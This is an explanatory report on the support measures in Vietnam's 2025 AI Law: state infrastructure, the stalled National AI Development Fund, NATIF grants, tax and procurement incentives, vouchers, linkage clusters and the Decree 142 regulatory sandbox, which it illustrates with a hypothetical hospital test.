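# How Vietnam's AI Law promotes AI: funding, sandboxes, infrastructure and talent

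## What does Vietnam's AI Law promise to do for AI, and how do its promises take effect?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), is the country's first general statute on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MoST) drafted it, the National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that research, develop, supply or use AI in Vietnam, but exempts work that serves only defence, security or cryptography. Many of its concepts come from the European Union's AI Act, according to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Suppliers classify their systems by risk, and higher-risk systems carry heavier duties.

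Article 5 of the law commits the state to developing AI as "an important driving force for growth, innovation, and sustainable national development", according to *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English translation published by the government's news service, VGP. Ten of the law's 35 articles, Articles 16 to 25, set out how the state will help the industry grow.

| Article | Subject | Main measure | Who settles the details |
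|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Infrastructure | Computing, shared data, testing platforms and Vietnamese and minority-language models as a public service | Government |
| 17 | Data | A National Database for AI at the state's National Data Center | Government; the Prime Minister lists priority datasets |
| 18 | Core technology | Priority for research on models, high-performance computing and chips | Government |
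| 19 | Strategy | A national AI strategy with indicators of progress | Prime Minister |
| 20, 25 | Market and firms | Procurement priority, incentives, support vouchers, help with compliance costs | Government |
| 21 | Regulatory sandbox | Testing under state supervision, with possible relief from legal duties | Government |
| 22 | National AI Development Fund | A non-profit state fund outside the ordinary budget | Government |
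| 23 | Talent | AI in compulsory schooling and a national training programme | Prime Minister, on a proposal from the education ministry |
| 24 | Linkage clusters | Preferential access to infrastructure for recognised networks of firms, universities and institutes | Government |

### How firm the commitments are

Some of these articles place a duty on the state. Article 16 requires it to invest in, build and operate AI infrastructure. Article 19 requires the Prime Minister to issue a strategy and review it at least once every three years. Article 23 makes basic AI content part of the compulsory school curriculum. Article 25 reads as an entitlement, since startups and small and medium-sized firms "shall be supported" with the cost of the law's compliance checks and get free model documents and self-assessment tools. But Articles 16 to 25 specify no sum of money, amount of computing power or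 date for first delivery, and they set no consequence for a ministry that fails to deliver.

When the state needs others to act, the law usually "encourages" them to do so but does not require it. The state encourages firms and universities to invest in infrastructure, private owners to share data, universities to design AI courses, and clusters to form. Universities, for example, do not have to offer AI degrees.

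Article 16 leaves unclear whether a firm can keep its private data centre out of the common network. Its second clause encourages firms to share infrastructure, but its fourth provides that infrastructure built by the state, firms and social organisations "shall be connected, shared, and exploited" under technical and security standards. The answer depends on the detailed rules.

Other benefits are defined only in other statutes. Article 20 sets no rate of its own but grants AI businesses "the highest incentives and support" available under the laws on science and technology, investment, the digital technology industry, high technology and digital transformation. Eight of the ten articles end by leaving the details to the Government. The other two, on strategy and talent, require a further document from the Prime Minister.

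### From the 2025 digital technology law to the adopted text

State support for AI firms predates the AI Law. The Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it includes public procurement preferences, a sandbox for innovative products, and separate frameworks for semiconductors and AI.

Law firms disagree about how much of the 2025 law still applies to AI. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its AI provisions continue alongside the new law, while Rajah & Tann Asia wrote that the new law replaces them. Rajah & Tann is right, because Article 33 of the AI Law repeals all of Chapter IV of the 2025 law, the chapter on AI, along with four provisions elsewhere in that law. The AI chapter was in force for two months. The rest of the 2025 law still applies,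 and it remains useful to AI firms because Article 20 of the AI Law refers them to it for incentives.

The new law changed considerably before it was adopted. An early version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October 2025 and has 56 articles. Drafting continued after that date, so comparing this version with the adopted law shows what had changed by December, but not who changed it or why.

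The provisions on money and deadlines were cut most between the October draft and the adopted law. The draft let the fund buy shares in startups, co-invest with others and put money into specialist venture capital funds. Article 22 as adopted mentions neither shares nor venture funds, but it still lists "investment" among the fund's activities, so the Government may be able to restore some of these powers by decree. The draft also gave firms an extra corporate tax deduction for spending on listed AI products, and gave cluster members breaks on land, telecommunications, energy and tax. The adopted law replaces the deduction with a general reference to preferential tax policies, and gives cluster members cheaper priority access to infrastructure, plus help with training and trade promotion.

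The adopted law also dropped the draft's timetable, which required the fund to be running within six months of the law's entry into force and the sandbox to follow after twelve months. The draft would also have created a National Commission on AI under the Prime Minister, with at least 30% of its members from outside the state, to coordinate ministries and publish findings on how well they had carried out the strategy. The adopted law has no such commission. Instead, MoST leads and the other ministries coordinate with it.

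Several smaller changes bear on what a firm can expect:

- The draft reserved procurement priority for AI products that domestic organisations had developed. Article 20 gives priority to AI products and services in general, "in accordance with the law on bidding". The news site VietnamPlus nevertheless reported a priority for domestically developed products. Any such preference would have to come from the bidding law.
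- Most data held by state bodies was to be "open by default" in machine-readable form. Article 17 speaks of openness, safety and controllability.
- Private infrastructure was to join the national network voluntarily. Article 16 no longer contains that word.
- A successful sandbox test exempted the firm from repeating equivalent technical tests. Under Article 21, a test result gives agencies a basis on which to "consider" relief.
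- For some procedures on the AI portal, the Government could have treated an agency's silence as approval. The adopted text drops the idea.

Some provisions became stronger in the adopted law. The draft relied partly on encouragement to get vouchers started, but Article 25 now provides that eligible firms and research groups "shall be supported" through them. The fund lost its explicit power to buy shares but gained rules that suit risky research, allowing it to accept failure, release capital outside the fiscal year and use simplified procedures for urgent work. Sandbox participants gained a right to technical advice, risk assessment and safety testing. The adopted law also creates demand for the national infrastructure by requiring important AI applications in essential sectors to run on it once the Prime Minister has listed them.

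Together, the changes moved the law away from fixed financial benefits and towards access and services, which cost the treasury less to promise and are harder for a firm to value in advance.

### From an article to a working service

In Vietnam, a law of this kind depends on lower-level legal instruments. The Government issues decrees that specify conditions and procedures, and the Prime Minister issues decisions containing lists, strategies and work plans. After that, someone has to provide a budget, and an office or computing centre has to start serving applicants.

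Vouchers depend on several steps after the law is passed, so a founder cannot tell from the law alone whether any voucher exists. Article 25 entitles a startup or research group with a feasible project to a voucher for computing, data, language models, testing or technical advice. It leaves the conditions to the Government, and a decree can then define who qualifies. Article 25 names no dedicated source of money for vouchers, so a public body has to find some, and the owners of the computers have to accept the voucher as payment.

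The main decree is Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP (Decree 142). Consultation on it began on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*. The Government adopted it on 30 April, and it took effect the next day, two months after the law did. Tilleke & Gibbins' law firm note *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes it as the first detailed guidance on applying the law. Its 46 articles cover the portal, risk classification, a three-level sandbox, infrastructure and data, clusters and vouchers, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). The decree gives most of the law's promotional articles implementing rules, but it does not by itself provide computing equipment or money.

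### Risk levels and the list of high-risk systems

Two of the promotional measures, the sandbox and the help with compliance costs, make sense only in light of the duties the law imposes. Article 9 divides AI systems into three risk levels. A high-risk system could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Everything else is low-risk. The provider, meaning whoever puts the system into service under its own name, classifies the system and must notify MoST before launch if it is medium- or high-risk.

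A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements of Article 14. These include risk management, data quality control, technical records and logs, and a design that lets people supervise the system and intervene. For some systems an outside body must carry out the assessment and certify the result, while for others the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. Either way, the provider may not put the system into service without a satisfactory result.

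Agencies may use sandbox test results to recognise a conformity assessment, or to waive or reduce duties under the law. This helps companies with high-risk products most, because low-risk systems have few duties to waive.

The number of products this covers depends on a list from the Prime Minister. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reported that Decree 142 tied high-risk status to this list, which was still in preparation when the decree came out. The list followed in Decision 33/2026, dated 30 June, which the government made public in early July. It took effect on 15 August and names 46 systems in six sectors. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one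 in judicial proceedings. The entries are narrow. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system is listed if it grants loans without a credit officer's independent approval, and a surgical robot is listed if it carries out treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings.

According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), only listed systems are subject to the heavier duties, and the decision also specifies whether each system's provider needs outside certification. Recruitment, for example, falls in none of the six sectors, so a startup that sells software for screening job applicants has no conformity assessment to pass and would not benefit from a subsidy for one.

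The deadlines further reduce the immediate value of relief. Listed systems that were already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 elsewhere. Systems that enter service within six months of 15 August also have until 1 March 2027. As of December 2026, no listed system has reached its deadline.

### The timetable and the portal

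Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung signed the work plan for the whole law, Decision 367/QĐ-TTg, on 28 February 2026, one day before the law took effect. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Promoting investment in AI infrastructure and national data on AI*, MoST had to draft the decrees and the rules for the fund, and to prepare the national strategy during 2026. The education ministry had to write the training programme. On 4 September, *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, presented a strategy running to 2030.

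The plan sets looser deadlines for the more expensive items. MoST is to build the portal, the AI database, computing capacity and language models "in 2026 and the following years", with no end date. It is to set up the fund in 2026–27 and develop clusters alongside it. The October draft's six-month rule would have required a working fund by 1 September 2026, six months after the law's effective date of 1 March. Decision 367 allows until the end of 2027, sixteen months longer.

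Provinces then write their own plans. Hanoi's plan, No. 170/KH-UBND of 24 April 2026, assigns tasks and deadlines to the city's agencies under Decision 367, according to the legal site Index.vn.

Article 8 provides for a single-window AI portal, Decree 142 regulates it, and MoST opened it on 28 August 2026, six months after the law took effect. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), companies can use the portal to apply for sandbox testing, notify MoST of a system's risk level, register systems, and file periodic reports and reports of serious incidents. The public can also look up assessment results and penalties there. A firm with a product to test can use the portal instead of visiting several agencies.

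The portal is also meant to direct firms to support programmes, infrastructure and shared data. It can only direct them to what other bodies have already set up, and Decision 367 gives MoST until the end of 2027 to set up the fund.

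## What happened to the National AI Development Fund, and what support can firms get?

The National AI Development Fund has not opened. In June 2026 MoST, the ministry due to create the fund, proposed not creating it. Firms that want state money for an AI project have had to use older schemes, chiefly the National Technology Innovation Fund (NATIF), which ran a call for AI projects in September and October. The other support in Articles 20, 24 and 25 depends largely on tax, bidding and small-business rules outside the AI Law.

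### The fund on paper

Article 22 describes a non-profit "off-budget state financial fund" that the Government establishes. "Off-budget" means the fund's money is held outside the state budget, though most of it could still come from taxpayers. VGP's translation of the law lists state budget allocations first among the fund's sources, followed by contributions, aid and sponsorship from Vietnamese and foreign donors.

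The article relaxes some ordinary rules of public finance. The fund accepts risk in science and technology, which should protect officials who back a sound project that then fails. It can release capital as a project progresses, regardless of the fiscal year, so a research team working from October to March would not have to stop and reapply in January. Strategic or urgent tasks get simplified procedures.

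The fund's spending priorities are AI infrastructure, core technologies, AI businesses, and training and attracting skilled people, and the Government may add others. Article 25 gives startups and small and medium-sized firms priority for the fund's support, so they would lose the most if it never opens.

MoST drafted a decree to put Article 22 into effect. *Vietnam plans $1.2 bln National AI Development Fund* (Hạ Chi, 2026) reported the decree's terms on 15 April. The ministry would manage the fund, and the state budget would supply VND 30 trillion (about $1.18 billion), starting with VND 1 trillion (about $38 million). The rest would follow in stages, depending on the budget's capacity and the fund's needs.

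Grants could cover up to 70% of a project's total cost, with priority for research and core technologies such as AI models, language processing, chips and safety tools. Other support could cover up to 50%. The share would depend on the project's nature and scale, and the Prime Minister would set it in exceptional cases. The fund could also invest in shared computing, data, platforms and models, and the draft exempted these investments from the ordinary public investment laws.

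### The reversal of 17 June 2026

The plan changed two months later. On 17 June, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung chaired a meeting about decrees that MoST had yet to deliver. *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds* (Vân Trường, 2026) reports that he agreed with the ministry's proposal to consult the Government again, this time about not creating a new fund. He told MoST to study how existing funds could take on AI tasks under clearly defined management rules.

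The only reason given in Vân Trường's report is that this would make better use of existing resources. The report gives no estimate of how much the new fund would have overlapped with others or how much the state would save.

Headlines overstated the outcome of the meeting. The title of Hạ Chi's *Không thành lập Quỹ trí tuệ nhân tạo quốc gia mới* (2026) means "No new national AI fund", but the deputy prime minister had only backed a request to the Government, which still had to answer it. It is unclear whether the Government has since made a formal decision.

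The meeting could not change the law either. Article 22 still provides for a fund and requires the Government to regulate its finances and organisation. Only the National Assembly can amend that text, and there is no sign that it has. Because the article sets no date, the Government can delay setting up the fund for some time without missing a statutory deadline. Decision 367 allows until the end of 2027.

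If the Government abandons the fund permanently, amending the law would be the clearest solution, since Articles 22 and 25 would otherwise provide for support from a body that does not exist. The Government might instead assign Article 22's tasks to an existing fund by decree, but lawyers could dispute whether that satisfies Article 22, which describes a separate fund with its own financial mechanism.

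### What NATIF offers instead

A month after the meeting, *Đề xuất Nhà nước hỗ trợ doanh nghiệp tối đa 3 tỉ* (Bạch Dương, 2026) reported a proposal for a pilot scheme in which the state would pay up to VND 3 billion towards each AI task. The scheme would support firms that had a practical problem and the data to work on it but lacked the resources to deploy AI. NATIF announced its call on 9 September and closed it on 10 October.

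Vietnam News' *NATIF offers grants of up to VNĐ3b for AI innovation in 2026* (2026) reports that enterprises and other organisations with legal status could apply for grants to use AI to create or significantly improve a product, service, process or business model. Each project could receive up to VND 3 billion (about $117,500) in state support and last no more than 12 months. The lead organisation also had to show how it would raise money from outside the state budget.

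Applicants had to state the source and quality of their data, whether they had the right to use it and how they would prepare it. The AI system had to meet requirements including Vietnamese language, integration with other systems and running costs. Báo Chính phủ's *Kêu gọi đề xuất nhiệm vụ đổi mới công nghệ* (2026) explained that the 12-month limit steers applicants towards fairly mature solutions rather than long research or trials.

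NATIF gave priority to six fields:

- manufacturing and processing
- agriculture and the processing of farm products
- healthcare and pharmaceuticals
- logistics and supply chains
- commerce, services and corporate management
- state administration

It also favoured applicants that had binding agreements with a research institute, a university or a small or medium-sized AI supplier. An AI startup could therefore benefit without applying itself, by finding a manufacturer or hospital that wanted its product and had the data to use it.

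If more projects qualified than NATIF could fund, it would fund them in the order their valid applications arrived. Because the window was only one month, this favoured firms that already had a partner, data and co-financing, whether or not their projects were the best. On 12 November, Dân trí's *Doanh nghiệp vừa và nhỏ có cơ hội được hỗ trợ* (2026) reported that MoST was still piloting the VND 3 billion model, under which experts and scientists help smaller firms apply AI. The number of grants awarded is unclear.

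For a project that costs VND 10 billion, the limits compare as follows.

| Scheme | Limit | Most it could pay | Left for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI fund, grant | 70% of total cost | VND 7 billion | VND 3 billion |
| Draft AI fund, other support | 50% | VND 5 billion | VND 5 billion |
| NATIF call | VND 3 billion per project | VND 3 billion | VND 7 billion |

The gap between the two grant limits grows with the size of the project. For a VND 100 billion project, the draft fund's limit would have been VND 70 billion, while NATIF's would still be VND 3 billion. Projects below about VND 4.3 billion lose little, because NATIF's cap exceeds 70% of their cost, unless NATIF also applies a percentage limit.

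The draft fund's first VND 1 trillion would pay for 333 NATIF grants at the maximum of VND 3 billion each, or 70% of the cost of 14 projects costing VND 100 billion each. That was a large first instalment for helping ordinary firms adopt AI, but a small one for building models and computing centres.

### Does Vietnam need a separate AI fund?

Article 22 requires the fund to avoid duplicating other state funds, which is an argument against creating a separate AI fund, since several state funds already exist. Besides NATIF, ministries and provinces have their own science and technology funds. Decree 268/2025 (vbpl.vn, 2025) provides for NATIF and these funds to use state money to subsidise the interest on bank loans for firms that adopt, transfer or develop technology.

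Larger investors can get support from the Investment Support Fund, which the Government set up under Decree 182 of 31 December 2024. The fund can pay up to half the initial investment costs of semiconductor and AI research and development projects, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam offers 50% subsidy for initial investment costs in AI and semiconductors*. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam offers up to 50% of initial investment costs* adds that other high-tech firms can get help with training, research, fixed assets and infrastructure.

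Some evidence also suggests that Vietnamese agencies struggle to spend the science money they already have. VnExpress' *Ít nhất 15% ngân sách chi sự nghiệp khoa học* (2026) describes a resolution that the National Assembly passed on 21 November 2026. The resolution requires agencies to deal with unallocated funds, and with money they have proposed to cancel or return to the budget, by the end of the year. Another fund would not solve this problem if the obstacle is a shortage of good projects or of officials able to assess them.

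But the same evidence can support a separate fund. If money is returned because annual budgets and cautious approvals suit research badly, Article 22 addresses the cause by tolerating failure and not tying the fund to the fiscal year. The existing schemes also leave a gap. A NATIF grant is too small and too short to develop a large language model, and the Investment Support Fund subsidises investors' own projects. The draft AI fund would have paid for infrastructure that many firms could share.

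Much therefore depends on whether the Government can give existing funds the freedoms that Article 22 promised the AI fund. The November resolution moves toward this by calling for urgent guidance on paying researchers a lump sum for agreed results, channelling money through science and technology funds, and accepting risk. It also calls for the national venture capital fund to be working effectively in 2027. Until the Government makes these changes, dropping the AI fund will hurt core research and shared infrastructure more than firms that want to adopt existing AI.

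The resolution also requires at least 15% of state spending on science in the 2027 budget to go to research on strategic technologies, a target from the Communist Party Politburo's Resolution 57. This could bring AI researchers more money, but they will share it with other strategic fields. The requirement does not create a new scheme for firms. Ministries and provinces must direct the money to tasks with a defined product, schedule and place of use, which again suits applied work better than open-ended research.

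### Tax and land rent

Article 20 entitles AI businesses to the highest incentives available under other laws, so a firm has to look up its rates in those laws. For a young company, the clearest terms are in Resolution 198/2025/QH15 on the private sector. Under the resolution, an innovative startup pays no corporate income tax on income from its innovative business for two years, then half the usual tax for the next four.

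PwC's *New regulations enhancing private sector incentives and support* (2026) covers Decree 20, which the Government issued on 15 January 2026 to guide these incentives. High-tech firms, small and medium-sized firms and innovative startups pay 30% less land rent for their first five years in industrial parks, clusters and technology incubators.

AI startups get these benefits because they are innovative or small firms, so startups in other fields can get them too. The AI Law adds little to them. The tax exemption is worth nothing to a company with no taxable profit, and companies still building their product often have none. The 30% cut in rent helps sooner, though a software team may need little land.

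### Public procurement

The state could help AI firms more by buying from them than by giving them grants, since a public contract brings income and a reference customer. Decree 142 gives AI products and services priority in public IT work, digital transformation projects, digital government and public services, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. The decree also encourages agencies to try new ways of ordering and buying.

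Viet An Law's summary mentions no price advantage or extra points for an AI bid. If there is none, the procurement priority may encourage an agency to choose an AI product over conventional software, but it does not favor one AI supplier over another. Any preference between suppliers would have to come from other laws.

The November resolution may also slow government purchases of AI. VnExpress reported that public bodies can expand their use of AI only after verifying its accuracy, legal basis, data security and effectiveness. A small supplier with no record in government will find these requirements harder to meet than an established one.

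### Help with the cost of compliance

Article 25 does not specify what share of a smaller firm's conformity assessment costs the state will pay. It provides for training and advice in addition to the free documents and self-assessment tools.

The free tools are easier to deliver than the subsidy for outside assessment. Decree 142 provides for an electronic tool from MoST that helps a provider assess and classify its own system, and Viet An Law says it is optional. The subsidy depends on there being licensed assessors, and in May 2026 VCI Legal wrote that it was still unclear which organisations had a licence. Few firms need the subsidy yet, because the list of high-risk systems is narrow and its first compliance deadline is 1 March 2027.

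### Support vouchers

Article 25 offers vouchers to innovative startups, small and medium-sized firms, science and technology organisations and research groups if they have a feasible innovation project, but it does not list large firms.

Decree 142 covers vouchers, but neither VCI Legal's summary nor Viet An Law's gives a value, a ceiling or an application procedure. It is also unclear whether any agency has issued an AI voucher. The AI portal should be the first place to look for one, because the decree requires it to publish support mechanisms.

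Applicants could easily confuse AI vouchers with other state vouchers. Decree 268/2025 provides for vouchers to support innovation in general. In November 2026 the National Assembly passed a Law on the Development of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises, which creates another kind from 1 July 2027. *Chính thức cấp “voucher” cho doanh nghiệp* (Vân Bảo and Minh Nguyễn, 2026) reports that a state agency will issue these on paper or electronically, and that firms will use them to pay for services they need to grow. *Doanh nghiệp nhỏ và vừa được cấp voucher hỗ trợ* (Dân trí, 2026) adds that holders may not sell or transfer them, and that the state can take them back after misuse.

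The new law could reach far more companies than the AI Law does. Small and medium-sized firms make up nearly 98% of Vietnamese businesses, according to VnEconomy's *Luật Phát triển doanh nghiệp nhỏ và vừa* (2026), and the law also widens their access to public procurement and cuts their land rent. A small AI firm may use its general voucher before it receives an AI voucher. It would help if the Government let firms apply for both vouchers with a single application.

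### Linkage clusters

Article 24 gives recognised members of an AI linkage cluster cheaper priority access to national AI infrastructure and to shared data and testing platforms. Members also get help joining state research projects.

Under Decision 367, these clusters will be centred in high-tech parks, digital technology zones and innovation centres, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026). Investors are to build laboratories, testing centres and auditing facilities there. The law also allows members to link up digitally, so a firm may not have to move to the park.

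A cluster member's benefits depend on the state recognising the cluster and on other programmes supplying the infrastructure. It is unclear whether the state has recognised any cluster, and discounted priority access to computing has no value until there is capacity to allocate. A small firm in its first five years in an industrial park or technology incubator can claim the rent reduction without waiting for a recognised cluster.

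### Which support is open to foreign firms?

Most of these provisions have no nationality requirement. Article 20 offers incentives to "organizations and individuals operating in the field of artificial intelligence", and Decree 142 applies to foreign participants in Vietnam. Article 24 does not limit cluster membership to Vietnamese firms. The NATIF terms that Vietnam News published require legal status and relevant business activities but not Vietnamese ownership, so a foreign-owned company registered in Vietnam may be able to apply.

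The Investment Support Fund is the scheme best suited to multinationals. VietnamPlus described the fund's AI and semiconductor support as aimed at the largest companies in those industries, after Vietnam lost several projects by global companies.

Other provisions favour local firms. Article 18 promotes domestic AI technologies and gives priority to models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and NATIF's Vietnamese-language requirements favour suppliers who already work in the language. Large companies, whether foreign or Vietnamese, cannot use the vouchers or compliance subsidies meant for startups and smaller firms.

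## What does the regulatory sandbox let a company do?

The regulatory sandbox lets a company test an AI system under state supervision, with some legal duties waived or relaxed and some protection from liability while the test lasts. It does not give the company the right to launch the system afterwards. Taking part is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### What Article 21 offers

Article 21 of the AI Law gives the agency discretion over whether a company's test results count towards a conformity assessment or reduce the company's duties. The article sets no deadline for this decision. Any relief applies only to requirements under the AI Law, so a company with good test results still needs any permits that other laws require.

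A company gets regulatory relief during the test through the certificate that admits it to the sandbox. The relief ends with the test, and anything the company wants after that requires a new decision.

Article 21 also requires agencies to fast-track applications and monitor each test. They can suspend or stop a test that threatens safety, security or people's legal rights.

Chapter IV of Decree 142 sets out the procedure. Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of MoST's department for digital technology and AI, explained it at a press conference covered in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). The news story cites Articles 21 and 22 of the AI Law for controlled testing, but only Article 21 deals with testing. Article 22 concerns the National AI Development Fund.

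### The three levels of testing

Decree 142 sets three levels of testing, and a test's level and location determine who approves it. The table combines the summaries by VCI Legal and Viet An Law.

| Level | Which tests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Tests within one province | The provincial People's Committee, which is the provincial government |
| 1 and 2 | Tests across two or more provinces, or by units under a ministry | A ministry or ministry-level agency |
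| 3 | Tests with high data or security risks, wherever they take place | Ministry of Public Security |

A system belongs in Level 3 if, for example, it processes sensitive personal data, state secrets, data the state classes as critical or core, or children's data that requires an impact assessment. It also belongs there if it connects directly to information infrastructure that is critical to national security.

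Neither law firm explains what separates Level 1 from Level 2. A company applies to the same authorities for both, but the risk controls in its application have to suit the level.

A company that wanted to test a crop-disease app in Can Tho would therefore apply to the city's People's Committee. If the test included farms in a neighbouring province, a ministry would decide. If the app also processed the farmers' sensitive personal data, the application would go to the Ministry of Public Security.

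These levels are separate from the AI Law's three risk levels. The sandbox level can depend on the data alone, so a low-risk product can still need Level 3 approval. Its developer would face the most demanding authority, even though the sandbox could relieve it of few duties under the AI Law.

### Applying for a certificate

Article 24 of Decree 142 sets the conditions and the contents of the application. Tú presented them as rules for Vietnamese generative AI models, but Viet An Law's summary covers AI systems in general, so generative models probably face the same conditions as other systems. According to that summary, an applicant needs:

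- a system that is innovative, uses new technology or is deployed in a new way
- a test plan with objectives, scope, duration, participants and risk controls
- measures to protect the rights of people and organisations affected by the test
- civil liability insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee, if the system directly threatens life and health or could cause large-scale property damage

The last condition could be the most expensive for a startup, but the cover must match the scope of the test, so a small test should need less cover.

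Viet An Law wrote that companies apply through the National Public Service Portal, the state's general website for administrative procedures. The AI portal has also accepted sandbox applications since it opened in August. It is unclear whether applications from the two sites now go through the same process.

Article 23 sets the time limit for a decision, but neither Tú's reported remarks nor Viet An Law's summary gives the number of days. The limit applies to valid applications, so the period may not begin if the file is incomplete. The authority must issue either a certificate or a notice of refusal.

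### What the certificate fixes

The certificate defines what the company may do. Tú said that it must specify:

- the scope, area and duration of the test
- its scale and limits
- technical requirements
- requirements for safety, security, data protection and risk management
- reporting duties and monitoring arrangements
- circumstances in which the authority may suspend or end the test
- legal duties that the company can skip, or meet in a reduced or adjusted form

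The last item is the main reason to apply, and a company should settle it before the test begins. The company should assume that any duty the certificate does not relax still applies in full. VCI Legal stresses that the relief applies only within the approved scope and that the certificate is not a commercial licence.

### Who is liable if a test causes harm?

Decree 142 leaves liability to the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, and Tilleke & Gibbins say controlled AI testing also takes place under that law. According to Tú, Articles 22 and 23 of the law govern when participants are exempt from civil liability (compensating people for damage), administrative liability (mostly fines) and criminal liability (prosecution). They also govern how the authorities determine any liability that remains.

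Tú said that participants are not exempt from all liability and must keep to the approved scope and conditions. For example, a company that tests on 500 people when its certificate allows 100 could not count on protection for the other 400.

It is unclear how much compensation a company would owe if it followed every condition and someone was still hurt. The insurance requirement suggests it could owe some, because a company with no civil liability would have nothing to insure.

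Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that sandbox participants must still comply with cybersecurity and personal data protection laws. Article 7 of the AI Law, in VGP's translation, prohibits using data to test AI in violation of those laws or of intellectual property law. A company that has no legal basis for using someone's medical records therefore cannot use them in the sandbox either.

The Government added penalties for breaching sandbox rules in Decree 415/2026, dated 19 November, which covers administrative violations in science and technology, according to Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). Báo Đầu tư's *Thử nghiệm công nghệ mới gây hậu quả nghiêm trọng* (2026) reported that fines can reach VND 100 million (about $3,900) when a test of new technology has serious consequences. The decree probably applies to AI tests, since Article 21 puts the AI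 sandbox under science law. For most companies, having to stop the test or pay compensation would cost more than the fine.

### Technical help during the test

Article 25(4) entitles enterprises in the sandbox to technical advice and to help with risk assessment, safety testing, and connecting with testing and accreditation facilities. This could help a startup more than relief from a few duties, because evidence from an outside safety test can also persuade customers.

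The article does not specify which body provides this help or state that it is free. It also covers only enterprises, so a university or public hospital that runs its own test may not be entitled to the help.

### An invented example: testing an assistant on patients' records

A hypothetical startup in Da Nang has built a generative AI assistant that reads patients' records and drafts discharge summaries for doctors to correct and sign. It wants to try the assistant for six months on 300 patients at one local hospital.

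The startup applies to the Ministry of Public Security for a Level 3 test because medical records are sensitive personal data. Da Nang's People's Committee would normally handle the application, since the test takes place in one province. Level 1 or 2 might be enough if the startup could anonymise the records so thoroughly that they no longer counted as personal data. But the test would be weaker, because the assistant has to handle the names, dates and free text found in real records.

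To prepare its file, the startup explains what is new about its assistant and writes a plan for the six months. A doctor will check every summary, and patients can refuse to take part. The startup also buys liability insurance. It could argue that the assistant does not directly threaten anyone's health, since a doctor signs each summary. But the ministry might not accept this, because a summary that omits an allergy could injure a patient.

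The certificate allows a test with 300 patients in two wards, requires a monthly report and adjusts some of the startup's record-keeping duties. In the third month the assistant leaves out an allergy, the doctor misses the error, and a patient becomes seriously ill. Decree 142 requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of confirming an incident that is an emergency or involves loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A report on the remedy follows within 15 days. The ministry can suspend the test.

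If the startup kept to its certificate, it can seek protection under the science law. Its position would be much worse if the patient had been in a third ward that the certificate did not cover. The hospital and the doctor would need to check their own liability, because the certificate may not protect them.

Suppose the ministry lets the test resume and the results are good. The startup now has six months of evidence from a real hospital and a record of working under supervision. It can ask agencies to take the results into account under Article 21, but it may gain little by asking. The high-risk list has only two healthcare entries, and an assistant that drafts text for doctors is probably not on it. If it isn't, the startup has no conformity assessment that the results could count towards.

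The startup still has no permission to deploy the assistant. It must classify the system, obtain any approval that health law requires and have a lawful basis for processing every new patient's records. Article 6 of the AI Law also requires AI in healthcare to be safe for patients, work reliably in real conditions and protect health data, and it lets ministries set detailed conditions. A version that talks directly to patients would probably be medium-risk, and if so, the startup would have to notify MoST before launch.

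This startup would benefit mainly during the test. The certificate gives the hospital a reason to agree to a trial it might otherwise refuse, and offers some legal protection if the trial goes wrong. A company with a listed high-risk system would have more to gain when the test ends.

### Does the sandbox speed up innovation?

Supporters argue that new products cannot improve if no one may try them. *Mở 'hộp cát' cho startup công nghệ* (Tuổi Trẻ, 2026) made this case for technology startups in general. In *Hà Nội* (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, 2026), Nguyễn Tố Quyên, deputy director of Hanoi's science and technology department, similarly said that the city's own sandbox lets innovations be proven in practice and not stop at ideas, research or laboratory tests. The argument is reasonable, but neither article is evidence that Decree 142 has brought any AI product to market sooner.

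Named critics of the AI sandbox are hard to find, so the objections here rest on the rules themselves.

One weakness is that each province can judge the tests within its borders, and provinces may differ in how strictly they read the same conditions. A company that expands its test to a second province has to deal with a different authority. But a local government can judge a small local test without waiting for a ministry, and a province that wants to attract AI firms has a reason to decide quickly.

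Companies also have to choose between several sandboxes, or work out whether they need more than one:

- **Digital technology:** Decree 353/2025 has governed a general sandbox since 1 January 2026. Viet An Law warns that an AI startup may fall under both this decree and Decree 142.
- **Banking:** The Government amended the rules for a separate banking sandbox on 6 October, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi một số quy định về Cơ chế thử nghiệm* (2026).
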